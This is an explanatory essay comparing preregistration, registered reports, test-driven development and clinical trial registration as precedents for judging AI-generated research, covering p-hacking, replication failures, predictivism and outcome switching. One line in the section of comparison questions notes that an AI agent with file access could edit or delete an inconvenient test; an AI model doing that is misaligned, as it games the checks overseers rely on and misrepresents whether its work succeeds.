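# Preregistration, registered reports and test-first development as precedents for judging AI-generated research

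## What it means to fix success criteria before results

In several branches of science and engineering, people write down what will count as success before anyone knows the outcome. A medical researcher names the measure that will decide whether a drug worked. A psychologist posts a dated analysis plan before collecting data. A programmer writes a check before writing the program that must pass it. Formal versions of this practice include preregistration, registered reports and test-driven development. All three predate the AI agents that now write code and analyse data, and how much carries over to those agents depends on what each practice does and why it might work. Most of the reasoning comes from statistics, so a few statistical terms need defining first.

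### Significance tests and false positives

Suppose someone claims to foresee coin tosses, and a sceptic tests the claim with 100 tosses. Someone who is only guessing will usually get about 50 right, so the sceptic works out how likely a guesser would be to do at least as well as the claimant. If the claimant gets 60 right, that probability is about 2.8%. Statisticians call this the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is nothing to find. The assumption that there is nothing to find is the null hypothesis, and the comparison is a significance test. By convention, most researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is 5% or lower, which here means at least 59 correct calls. A guesser will still score that high in a little under one test in twenty, and such a result is called a false positive because it is significant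 even though the null hypothesis is true.

The calculation of a p-value assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean, as people often think, that the hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains this error and points out that the calculation rests on many further assumptions, including that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. A small p-value may mean that the null hypothesis is false, or that somebody chose that p-value because it was small. The paper adds that the 5% cut-off is part of a study's design and is fixed in advance, whereas the p-value is unknown until someone computes it. An ordinary significance test therefore already has one success criterion set before the result, but it leaves open nearly everything about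 how the researcher arrives at the p-value.

The arithmetic of selection is simple. Take a researcher who runs 20 independent tests, where the null hypothesis is true in every one. Each test has a 0.95 chance of correctly coming out non-significant, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one "finding" is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64,

or about 64%. For k independent tests at cut-off α the formula is 1 − (1 − α)^k, and *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* gives the value for ten tests as 40%. A reader who sees all 20 results will shrug at the single success, since one in 20 is what chance produces on average. A reader who sees only the success has no way to tell it from an honest single test.

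### How one study can contain many tests

Researchers more often bias their results through choices within a single study than by running 20 experiments and hiding 19. They have to decide when to stop collecting data, which participants to exclude, which measures to combine and which background variables to control for. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) named these choices researcher degrees of freedom. Its example of an innocent-looking choice is which reaction times to discard as too fast to be real responses. Across roughly 30 articles from one journal, some used a cutoff of 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, and others used percentages or standard deviations. Because any of these rules is defensible, a researcher can pick whichever gives the nicer result and still justify it.

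To measure how often flexible analysis produces false positives, Simmons and colleagues generated 15,000 random data sets with no real effect in them and analysed each one in the different ways a researcher might try. Each data set began with two groups of 20 observations. The table gives the share of data sets in which at least one analysis was significant at the 5% level.

| Choice left open | False positives |
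|---|---|
| Two outcome measures, tested separately and averaged | 9.5% |
| Ten more observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Controlling for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Keeping or dropping one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

Taking four modest liberties with a study raises the chance of a false positive almost as much as running 20 independent tests. Repeated peeking at the results is harmful even by itself. A researcher who starts with ten observations per group, tests again after every additional one per group and stops at significance or at 50 will get a false positive 22% of the time when there is no real effect. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop collecting data based on interim results.

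"False-Positive Psychology" also reports a real experiment. Students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" turned out to be nearly a year and a half younger, by their birth dates, than students who listened to a neutral instrumental (p = 0.040). Every number in the paper's short write-up of the experiment was true, but the write-up left out that 34 students had taken part, not 20, that a third group had heard a different song, that the experimenters had checked for significance after about every ten participants, and that they had collected a dozen or so measures. Without a statistical control for the age of each student's father, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.33).

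Trying several analyses and reporting those that come out significant is p-hacking. It doesn't require bad faith, and the 2011 article attributes it to ambiguous choices combined with a wish for a result. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recalled that many researchers, themselves included, readily admitted to dropping measures, conditions or participants, and thought it "wrong the way it is wrong to jaywalk." HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known) is presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come first, even if the analysis itself is ordinary. Publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results, doesn't require misconduct by any researcher. If 20 laboratories each run one honest test of a false idea and journals print only the significant results, the 64% chance of at least one false positive applies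 to the literature as a whole.

This is a reason to separate exploratory research, which looks for claims in the data, from confirmatory research, which tests a claim fixed in advance. Most hypotheses come from exploration, and nobody in this debate wants to ban it. Under the 2011 article's proposal, researchers need only label it as exploration or follow it with an exact repeat of the design and analysis that "worked". Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether the order of hypothesis and data matters in itself or only as a sign of how much searching went on.

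### The replication crisis

A respected psychology journal helped spread these worries beyond methodologists when it published evidence for precognition. *Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011) reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Most of them reversed the order of events in a well-known psychological effect. In Experiment 1, 100 Cornell students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the picture and its position only after the guess. Students found erotic pictures 53.1% of the time, against 50% by chance (p = 0.01), and did no better than chance on other pictures. Eight of the nine experiments gave significant results. Readers who could not believe in precognition had to consider whether the same methods could produce other false findings.

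Attempts to repeat the work mostly failed. Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012), in *Failing the Future*, registered in advance three replications of Experiment 9, a memory test in which people had seemed to recall more of the words they would practise afterwards. The replications had 150 participants in total and did not find the effect. They also noticed that Bem's software recorded several variables that the article never mentioned, including test anxiety and experience with meditation, so readers could not know how many relationships anyone had examined. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, repeated the curtain experiment. A panel of 15 proponents and 14 opponents of the psychic interpretation agreed on the protocol beforehand, and 2,115 participants then guessed right on 49.89% of 37,836 trials with erotic images.

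The effect still has defenders. Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues (2016), in *Feeling the future*, pooled 90 experiments from 33 laboratories. But pooling doesn't remove any selection that went into the separate studies, and one large study on terms that both camps had accepted seems the better evidence. Kekecs and colleagues calculated, however, that the large study would probably have missed a true success rate of 50.2% or less.

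*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, by Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (Nature, April 2026), is the largest recent test of how often findings less remarkable than precognition fail to replicate. Replication teams tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, across fields from economics to education. They had each design peer reviewed and preregistered it, and the typical replication was large enough to be almost certain of detecting an effect of the original size. The replications gave a significant result in the original direction for 151 of the 274 claims (55.1%), or 49.3% when each paper was counted once. The typical effect was a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

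Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures of successful replication and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Effects are bound to shrink somewhat when a project repeats only positive results, because chance overestimates are more likely to have been significant. A failed replication can also be a false negative, or can differ from the original in some unnoticed way. These results therefore don't show that half of social science is false. The project also did not test why claims failed, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from p-hacking and how much from small samples or poor measurement. In a subsample of 200 papers, an estimated 89.6% of all claims were significant, whether or not they were candidates for replication, which is a direct sign of publication bias.

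Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018) think the usual name for this episode, the replication crisis, is backwards, because the problems were decades old and psychologists were now starting to run replications, enlarge their samples and preregister.

### Three practices

An alternative to fixing the analysis in advance is to leave the choices open and compensate with a stricter significance cut-off. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* takes this approach, treating the problem as a case of multiple testing. Simmons and colleagues had rejected it in 2011, arguing that nobody can say how many choices contributed to a given finding. They preferred disclosure. Only one of their six rules for authors, on when to stop collecting data, required a decision beforehand, and most of the others required authors to report what they had measured, dropped or controlled for. By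 2018 they had moved to preregistration, partly because outsiders can verify it.

Preregistration is a time-stamped public record of a study's hypotheses, design or analysis plan, made before the outcomes are known. On AsPredicted, a website launched in 2015, a researcher answers eight questions and receives a dated one-page document, which stays private until the researcher releases it. The questions cover the hypothesis, the main measure, the conditions, the exact analyses, the rules for excluding observations and the sample size. A researcher can preregister a question and a method of answering it without predicting a result. Some preregistrations include a pre-analysis plan, which specifies the exact tests, variables and exclusions, while others contain little more than a hypothesis.

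In a registered report, peer review begins before there are results. Researchers send a journal their question and methods, and reviewers criticise the plan while it can still be changed. The journal then offers in-principle acceptance, which is a promise to publish whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the approved plan. After the study, reviewers check whether the researchers kept to the plan and whether the results support the conclusions. Kekecs and colleagues published their precognition study in this format, and decided before collecting data what they would conclude from each possible outcome.

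Test-driven development arose in software engineering, independently of the replication crisis. The programmer writes a small automated test that fails because the code it checks does not exist yet, writes just enough code to pass it, then tidies the code and starts again. For a function that applies discounts, the test might check that a price of 80 with 25% off gives 60. The source of that expected answer is called the test oracle, and here it is the programmer's own arithmetic. Repeated attempts are a normal part of this method, although they would ruin a significance test. A worthless analysis passes a significance test by luck one time in twenty, so 20 tries are likely to produce a pass. A discount function does not pass by luck in this way, but it can still pass for a bad reason, such as being written to return 60 whatever the input.

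### Four questions for comparing them

All three practices fix the success criterion before the result, but they differ in many other ways. If one of them works, the reason may be this order or some other feature that accompanies it. Four questions help distinguish these explanations.

1. What exactly is fixed? "We will compare the two groups" leaves open every choice in the table above, while a full pre-analysis plan closes most of them. A software test fixes the answer for particular inputs and leaves the others to the programmer's judgement.

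2. Who fixes it? In an ordinary preregistration the researcher decides alone, and in test-driven development the person who writes the test usually writes the code as well. Someone who will be judged by a criterion has a reason to choose an easy one. Reviewers have a say in a registered report, and the precognition panel gave one to people who expected the opposite result.

3. Can the worker change the criterion or work around it? A time stamp prevents a researcher from quietly rewriting a plan. It cannot prevent someone from running the study first and registering it afterwards. AsPredicted opens by asking whether any data exist already, and depends on an honest answer. A programmer can edit or delete an inconvenient test, and so can an AI agent with access to the same files.

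4. Who checks compliance, and what happens if the check fails? A plan constrains very little if nobody compares it with the finished article. Simmons and colleagues argued that compulsory disclosure would turn a harmless-looking omission into a false statement that could end a career, but they made this depend on editors and reviewers enforcing the rules. In software a machine can run the tests after every change, although a person still has to decide what a failure will hold up. Even a faithful comparison of plan and article has a gap in the middle, because neither document proves that the researchers collected the data as they described. Kekecs and colleagues tried to close it by sending each response straight to a public repository as it came in, and by giving outside auditors the job of looking for departures from the protocol.

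## Why the order of criterion and result might matter

The argument for fixing a success criterion in advance is that one study can usually produce many results, the researcher reports only some of them, and readers cannot see how the researcher chose. A dated record of the criterion, made beforehand, either prevents this selection or lets readers see it. A result that matches such a record therefore deserves more trust than the same result without one.

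The premise that researchers pick from many possible results holds for most research but not all. Maziarz (2026), in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, cites a count of nearly 7,000 ways to process and analyse data from functional brain scans. But Lakens (2019), in *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science*, points out that theory sometimes dictates the analysis completely, or the data allow only one. In those cases, there is no selection among results for registration to prevent.

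Readers can occasionally tell from the article alone that results were selected. Choi (2024), in *Preregistration and Predictivism*, notes that Bem's nine precognition experiments were an odd assortment, and thinks the simplest explanation is that they were chosen for their statistical significance. More often, the article gives no sign of selection. In one of Choi's examples, an article reports 20 coin tosses that alternate perfectly between heads and tails, but the registered plan was for 35 tosses, and someone dropped the 15 that broke the pattern.

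The premise about the record is the weakest, because a plan may be vague or never checked. Some researchers also write the plan after they know the results, which is called PARKing (preregistering after results are known).

### Two researchers with the same result

Suppose Ruth and Omar each study whether a training course improves memory. They collect identical data, run the same test and report p = 0.03, but only Ruth registered the analysis beforehand. Should a reader believe her more?

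The data are the same, so the difference must be in what the reader knows about where the p-value came from. If Ruth's registration is specific and honest, she did not try eight measures of memory and keep the best one. Omar may have done that, or he may have written the same plan in a private notebook and followed it. The difference disappears if Omar produces the notebook and the reader has good reason to trust it, or if Ruth's registration contains only the words "we will compare the two groups".

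Lakens makes the same point about the purpose of preregistration. A researcher with a perfect memory could prevent bias with a mental note of the planned analysis, so the reason to write the plan down and publish it is to convince other people. How much readers gain from Ruth's registration therefore depends on what they would otherwise have assumed, and some arithmetic gives a rough idea of the gain.

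### How much a positive result is worth

Imagine a field that tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10% are true. The tests have 80% power, which means that they detect a real effect 80% of the time. The 100 true hypotheses give 80 positive results. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the 900 false hypotheses give another 45. So 80 of the 125 positive results are true, or 64%. (This only happens to match the chance of at least one false positive in 20 tests.)

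If researchers try several analyses of each hypothesis and the false-positive rate rises to 30%, the 900 false hypotheses give 270 positive results. Now only 80 out of 350 are true, or 23%. In general, if π is the share of hypotheses that are true and α is the false-positive rate,

share of positive results that are true = (π × power) / (π × power + (1 − π) × α).

This is slightly unfair to the flexible researchers, because trying more analyses also uncovers more real effects. But even if they found all 100, only 27% of their 370 positive results would be true. The plausibility of the hypotheses makes a bigger difference, as the next table shows for tests with 80% power.

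| Hypotheses that are true | Positive results that are true, at 5% false positives | At 30% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 3% |
| 10% | 64% | 23% |
| 50% | 94% | 73% |

If half of unregistered researchers run one planned test and the other half search, their average false-positive rate is 17.5%. If 10% of hypotheses like Ruth's and Omar's are true, a reader should then give Omar's result about a 34% chance of being true and Ruth's 64%. Ruth's figure assumes that registration holds her false-positive rate to 5%, which is an empirical question.

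The calculation also shows that some kinds of searching do less harm than others. Suppose Omar tested 20 hypotheses once each, each with a 10% chance of being true, and reported one of the significant results. That result would still have a 64% chance of being true, because the search changed neither each test's false-positive rate nor each hypothesis's plausibility. The chance would be lower if he had tried several analyses of one hypothesis, or searched among hypotheses so unlikely that nobody would have proposed them. He would also mislead readers if he claimed he had a special reason to expect the hypothesis he reported to be true.

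### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have argued about a broader version of this question since the nineteenth century. A theory accommodates a fact if someone built the theory to fit it, and predicts the fact otherwise. Predictivism is the view that a fact supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar".

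John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that it seems real because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that reason provides the extra support. A guess made without such a reason gains no support from being stated first. On his view, hypotheses stated in advance tend to belong in a lower row of the table above, where more hypotheses are true to begin with.

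Timing turned out to be a poor way to define prediction. Astronomers knew of an anomaly in Mercury's orbit before Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it, but physicists still count the anomaly as strong evidence for the theory because Einstein had not used it to build the theory. Most philosophers in this debate therefore ask whether the theorist used the data, not when the data arrived. Registering a hypothesis before the data exist is only one way to guarantee that nobody used them.

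Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, used a thought experiment to explain why it might matter whether someone used the data to arrive at a claim. One person watches 99 tosses of a normal-looking coin, then lists the results and predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results in advance, ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both have asserted the same sequence, and the same 99 tosses agree with it. The people Maher asked thought the first person had about a 50% chance of being right about the last toss, and the second close to 100%.

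They reasoned that the second person must have some reliable method, even if nobody can imagine what it is. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2^99, or about 1 in 600 billion billion billion. Even a reader who had put the odds against such a method at a billion to one should now be almost certain it exists.

In Maher's analysis, if the reader already knows that a method is perfect or that it is pure guesswork, it normally makes no difference whether the person saw the tosses first. Prediction is informative because readers don't know how good the method is. Philosophers call this view weak predictivism, since it values prediction only as a sign of something else, while strong predictivists think prediction matters in itself. The case for preregistration needs only the weak version. Choi adds that a registry can help readers judge a method because it lists a laboratory's failed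 predictions along with its successes, while journals print mostly the successes.

Maher's historical case is the periodic table. Mendeleev's 1871 table covered 62 known elements and had gaps, and he described the undiscovered elements that would fill three of them. Chemists were sceptical until two of these, gallium and scandium, were discovered and matched his descriptions. The Royal Society gave Mendeleev a medal in 1882, four years before the third was discovered. Going from 62 elements to 64 added very little evidence, so Maher concludes that chemists were impressed because Mendeleev had predicted the last two.

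The philosopher Marc Lange raised a complication by changing the coin example. If the 99 tosses alternate strictly between heads and tails, the person who only watched them seems just as likely as the predictor to be right about the next one. An obvious pattern can persuade people without any prediction, but only if they have seen all the tosses. Choi's article with the 15 missing tosses exploits this.

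Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober give a further reason for caution about accommodation. Real data contain random error, and a theory adjusted to fit them very closely will partly fit the error, which statisticians call overfitting. A theorist who never used the data cannot have overfitted them, so a reader who knows the data weren't used can rule out this problem.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo emphasizes the quality of the test. A claim has passed a severe test if it would very probably have failed had it been false. Ruth's single planned test with p = 0.03 meets this standard, because if the training did nothing, the test would have given a less impressive result 97% of the time. Omar reports the same p-value, but if he would have kept trying analyses until one worked, his claim would probably have passed even if it were false.

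Searching the data for a hypothesis does not always make a test less severe. Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, gives the example of police who compare DNA from a crime scene with every profile in a database. They find their suspect by searching, but the match is still strong evidence because false matches are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that each profile has a one-in-a-billion chance of a false match and the database holds a million profiles. The chance of any false match in the whole search is then about 0.1%, whereas a search through 20 tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance of a false positive.

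Lakens justifies preregistration on the grounds that it lets other people judge how severe a test was, though it does not in itself make the study better or worse. Because the planned analysis alone is not enough to judge severity, he wants researchers to also state which results would count against their prediction. He compares this to darts, where hitting the bullseye is more impressive if the player said "bullseye" beforehand than if the player said "the board".

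Readers can still disagree about what to conclude from a registration. Lakens imagines researchers who registered a prediction of a straight-line relationship between two variables, failed to find it and reported a curved one instead. A reviewer who has seen the same curve in several unpublished studies isn't troubled by the change. The reviewer then gets the raw data and discovers that the researchers stopped collecting data earlier than planned and calculated their main measure in eight ways, only one of which produces the curve. The reviewer now thinks the curve has not been severely tested. Lakens considers both judgements reasonable, given what the reviewer knew each time.

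Some statisticians do not accept that a search changes the evidence. Suppose again that someone calls 60 out of 100 coin tosses correctly. That score is about 7.5 times as probable if the person has a 60% success rate as if the person is guessing. According to the likelihood principle, which many Bayesians accept, that ratio is all the data contribute to a comparison of the two hypotheses. The ratio is the same whether the experimenter planned 100 tosses or stopped when the score looked good. Mayo objects that an experimenter who stops when the score looks good will be wrong more often. She sees a tension between the likelihood principle and the popular enthusiasm for preregistration.

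In practice the two camps can agree on more than this suggests. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a Bayesian psychologist, defends preregistration in *A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"* because people revise their idea of what was plausible after seeing the results, and someone else has often already selected the data they see. He accepts that a perfectly consistent Bayesian robot with unbiased data would not need preregistration.

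### Weak theories and public criticism

Wagenmakers was replying to a paper by Aba Szollosi and colleagues, later published as *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020). They argue that a statistical test reveals something about a theory only to the extent that the statistical model matches the theory, and that in psychology the match is usually poor. If someone correctly guesses the outcome of an experiment at random, nobody should trust the "theory" behind the guess, and registering the guess would not improve the theory. Szollosi and colleagues also see no reason to dismiss an explanation because someone thought of it after seeing the result, so long as other researchers test its many implications just as strictly.

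Wagenmakers agrees that preregistration does not make up for a weak theory. He thinks its purpose is to stop the analyst's wishes from influencing the result, and he challenges the critics to name a psychological theory that permits only one analysis. Astrophysicists have stronger theories than psychologists and still use blinded analysis, which hides the real result from the analysts while they choose their methods. *Even those with strong theories should preregister their studies* (2025), a talk at a psychology conference, adds that few people have the skill or time to work out whether somebody else's theory is strong. The lucky guess resembles Maher's predictor after a single toss, because one success is weak evidence for a method, registered or not, while a long run of successes would be strong evidence.

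The psychologist Mark Rubin (2025) questions the link between preregistration and severity in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, which contrasts Mayo's definition of severity with Karl Popper's. On Popper's definition, a test is severe if the observed result is much more probable given the hypothesis and background knowledge than given background knowledge alone. Anyone can judge this from the published hypothesis and evidence, without knowing what the researcher tried in private, and rival scientists have an incentive to look for flaws. Rubin similarly argues that if an article draws a conclusion about one hypothesis from one test at the 5% level, the error rate for that conclusion is 5%, regardless of any tests of other hypotheses.

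The arithmetic supports Rubin when the hypotheses are separate. When Omar tested 20 of them, his reported result kept its 64% chance of being true. Rubin's argument is harder to accept if Omar ran 20 analyses of the same hypothesis. The reader wants to know whether the training improves memory, and cares about the measure Omar ended up with only as evidence of that. Rivals can criticise his choice of measure, but they will do it better if they know about the other 19.

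Rubin's second argument is that a preregistration that allows deviations is no better than none for judging severity in Mayo's sense. Advocates call a preregistration "a plan, not a prison", and let researchers switch, for example, from one version of a t-test to another when the data violate an assumption of the first. Over many repetitions, a procedure that permits such switches would include an unknown number of different tests, so nobody can calculate its error rate.

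That seems too strong, because a rate can be unknown without being high. If Ruth discloses a single switch between two tests, each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one gives a false positive is at most 10%. Her result would then have at least a 47% chance of being true, which is lower than 64% but about twice the 23% for a flexible researcher. Rubin could answer that this counts only the switch Ruth made and ignores those she would have made if the data had come out differently. Registration therefore doesn't guarantee that the error rate is exactly 5%.

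In *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (2021), Devezer and colleagues question the common rule against using the same data both to suggest a hypothesis and to support it. The philosopher Colin Howson had given a counterexample. Someone draws tickets from an urn many times, putting each one back, finds that 60% are black and concludes that about 60% of the tickets in the urn are black. The data suggested this hypothesis and also support it very well. The objection succeeds against a blanket rule, but everyone can see how Howson's hypothesis came from the data and can work out the margin of error. When researchers leave their search for a hypothesis out of the article, readers cannot allow for it.

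### Hindsight and choosing a favourable plan

Preregistration might also help researchers to be honest with themselves. Hindsight bias is the tendency to feel, after learning an outcome, that one had expected it all along. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2018) lists it among the ordinary biases that lead researchers to mistake after-the-fact explanations for predictions. *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?* (Blank, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) reports what it calls the first empirical test of this question, using a sample of people presenting posters at scientific conferences.

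Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports that the 351 presenters said how expected their results seemed in retrospect, and that their answers had practically no correlation with whether they had preregistered (r = −0.01). Blank and colleagues were surprised, and suspect that psychologists have overestimated how general hindsight bias is. The presenters chose whether to preregister, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A result can also seem expected because the researcher really did predict it. Still, the study does not support the idea that registration protects researchers from this bias. It did not test whether registration helps readers detect selective reporting.

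Even if every registration were complete and followed exactly, researchers could still pick the design most likely to give a publishable result and then register it. Maziarz calls this pre-hacking. Journals favour results that differ from those already published, and results often depend on small design choices. Researchers who know their field have some idea how different choices will affect the result. Unlike PARKing, pre-hacking does not require looking at the study's own data first.

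One of his examples is the choice of placebo. A company that wants its drug to look effective can compare it with a sugar pill. A placebo that imitated the drug's side effects might produce a stronger response in the control group, and so a smaller difference between the groups. The company can also enrol only the patients most likely to benefit.

A public registry at least lets readers count how many teams have tested the same treatment. Maziarz replies that counting is not enough when the teams have chosen different designs, because their results will then vary by more than chance. The p-value in the placebo trial may still be accurate, since the drug did do better than a sugar pill, but the company chose that comparison with a good idea of how it would turn out. An earlier time stamp would not fix that problem, though it could be fixed by an independent reviewer with the power to insist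 on the other placebo.

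## Clinical trial registration and outcome switching

Clinical trials are the oldest large-scale case of researchers publicly setting success criteria in advance. Researchers describe each trial in a public database called a trial register, ideally before the trial starts. Each entry is dated and has an identification number, which journals are supposed to print with the article so that readers can look up the plan. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register and the world's largest, held more than 477,000 studies in early 2024. It keeps the old versions of every entry, so researchers who amend a plan cannot erase the original.

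The most important part of an entry for judging a result is the primary outcome, the one measure chosen in advance to determine whether the trial succeeded. A trial of a heart drug might record deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure, cholesterol and days in hospital. If a significant benefit on any of these six counted as success, a useless drug would have about a 26% chance of succeeding (1 − 0.95^6, if the outcomes were independent). Naming one as primary reduces the chance to 5%. Researchers still report the others, as secondary outcomes, but a good result on one of them does not make the trial a success if it failed on its primary outcome.

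Outcome switching is reporting outcomes that differ from those specified in advance, without disclosing the change. Researchers may drop the primary outcome, promote a secondary one, add a new one, or change when or how they measure an outcome. A changed definition is the hardest switch to spot because the outcome's name can stay the same. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of "bleeding". The estimated reduction in the odds of bleeding was 77% under one definition and 6% under another, and the p-values ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89.

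An entry that says only "bleeding" therefore leaves the researchers a lot of freedom. Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026), in *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, list what a complete definition needs: the measuring instrument, the value taken from each patient (such as a final score or a change in score), any cutoff, whether the analysis treats the result as a number or a category, and the time of measurement.

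### How registration became compulsory

The US Congress passed the first of these rules in 1997. According to the National Library of Medicine, the law covered trials of whether drugs work against serious or life-threatening diseases. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 to hold the entries. The law had a large gap because it did not require entries to include primary and secondary outcomes. A 2007 law added that requirement, as Pharmaceutical Executive's *Publish or Perish* explains.

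Journal editors acted faster than Congress. In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members include several of the most prestigious medical journals, announced that it would make registration a condition of publication. Under the rules in *Clinical Trials Registration*, member journals would consider a trial that began on or after 1 July 2005 only if its researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. Researchers whose trials were already under way could register them late. The editors had no legal powers, but researchers who wanted to publish in these journals had to comply.

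The 2007 law extended mandatory registration to most drug and medical device trials beyond the earliest phase, and required researchers to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov. It also introduced fines of up to $10,000 a day, and that maximum had risen above $12,300 by 2019, according to Boston University's *Historical Highlights of ClinicalTrials* (2019).

Researchers in the United States face two deadlines for registering clinical trials. Georgia Tech's *ClinicalTrial.gov Requirements* says the law requires them to register within 21 days after the first participant enrols, update the entry at least once a year and generally post results within a year of completion. ICMJE's *Clinical Trials* sets the journal editors' earlier deadline, which calls for registration, with 24 items of information, by the time the first patient consents to take part. A drug trial can therefore meet the legal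 deadline but register too late for the journals. The editors' policy also covers surgery, behavioural treatments and other trials outside the US law.

Enforcement has been light. In March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the register. That October it sent formal noncompliance letters to two companies (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). These actions address missing results, but not researchers who post results for a different outcome from the one they planned.

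### Fewer successes after 2000

If registration stops researchers from choosing their outcome after seeing the data, positive results should become rarer. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this decline in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) and in 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%). None of the earlier trials was registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and all of the later ones were.

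This before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of registration, because anything else that changed around 2000 could also have lowered the success rate. No year had both registered and unregistered trials to compare. Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the drop.

| Rival explanation | What Kaplan and Irvin concluded |
|---|---|
| Later trials tested drugs against effective treatments instead of placebos | Unlikely: 60% of earlier and 64% of later trials used a placebo |
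| Drug companies had less influence on later trials | Unlikely: 23 of the 25 later trials had company funding or donated drugs |
| Earlier null results never reached print | Unlikely: researchers publish nearly all trials of this size |
| Researchers were running out of effective drugs | Unlikely: nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied |
| Ordinary heart care improved, so new treatments had less to add | Possible |
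| The institute became more involved in designing trials | Possible: it took a direct part in nearly 80% of later trials |

A change in the kind of outcome measured does not seem to explain the drop either. Many earlier trials measured outcomes such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, which a drug can often improve without preventing deaths. But the drop also appears among trials that counted events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's list, 7 of 14 earlier trials of this kind found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

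The best evidence that registration mattered comes from the secondary outcomes. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart disease. If these did not include the two trials that succeeded on their primary outcome, 14 of the 25 (56%) could have claimed a success had the researchers been free to choose which outcome to emphasize. That is about the same as the success rate before 2000. Outcome switching could therefore have produced the earlier rate, though these figures don't establish that the earlier researchers switched.

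The dates are a problem for this interpretation. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then, two of them as early as 1991. The entries for those 18 cannot have fixed the outcome before the trial began. Large heart trials run for years, so the entries may still have fixed it before anyone saw the results. However, US law did not yet require an entry to name a primary outcome. A protocol (the detailed plan of a trial) agreed with the institute may have constrained the researchers more than the register did. Kaplan and Irvin say that their study cannot establish cause.

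### Checking articles against plans

Kaplan and Irvin looked for switching indirectly, by comparing success rates. In 2015 a group at Oxford University compared articles directly with trial plans. Its project, *COMPare*, covered every trial published over six weeks in five leading journals: the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. For each trial, the team used a protocol written before the trial started, or the register entry if there was none. The team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article declared the change.

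Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had undeclared discrepancies. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and gave results for 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without declaring them as new. A single missing secondary outcome was enough to count as a discrepancy, so the 87% figure overstates how often the main finding was in doubt. But in 19% of trials, at least one planned primary outcome was missing from the article.

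The team sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* published most of the letters it received, after an average delay of 150 days.

The editors of *Annals* defended their articles by arguing that nobody can design a trial perfectly at the outset. Planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be "suboptimal or wrong", they wrote, and pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". *COMPare* replied that it did not object to changes. It judged articles against CONSORT, a set of trial-reporting guidelines that allows researchers to change outcomes if the article says so and explains why. The team followed this rule when it added two outcomes to its own study after the start. Articles in *Annals* disclosed the change for only 6% of their new outcomes.

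Trial plans sometimes need to change. *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials* (Mott, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2026) found that 90 of 100 publicly funded British trials had changed their methods after ethical approval. Common reasons included advice from oversight committees, the Covid-19 pandemic and new clinical guidance. The changes to outcomes may mostly have been sensible, but only 33% of them appeared in the register and 74% in the final report.

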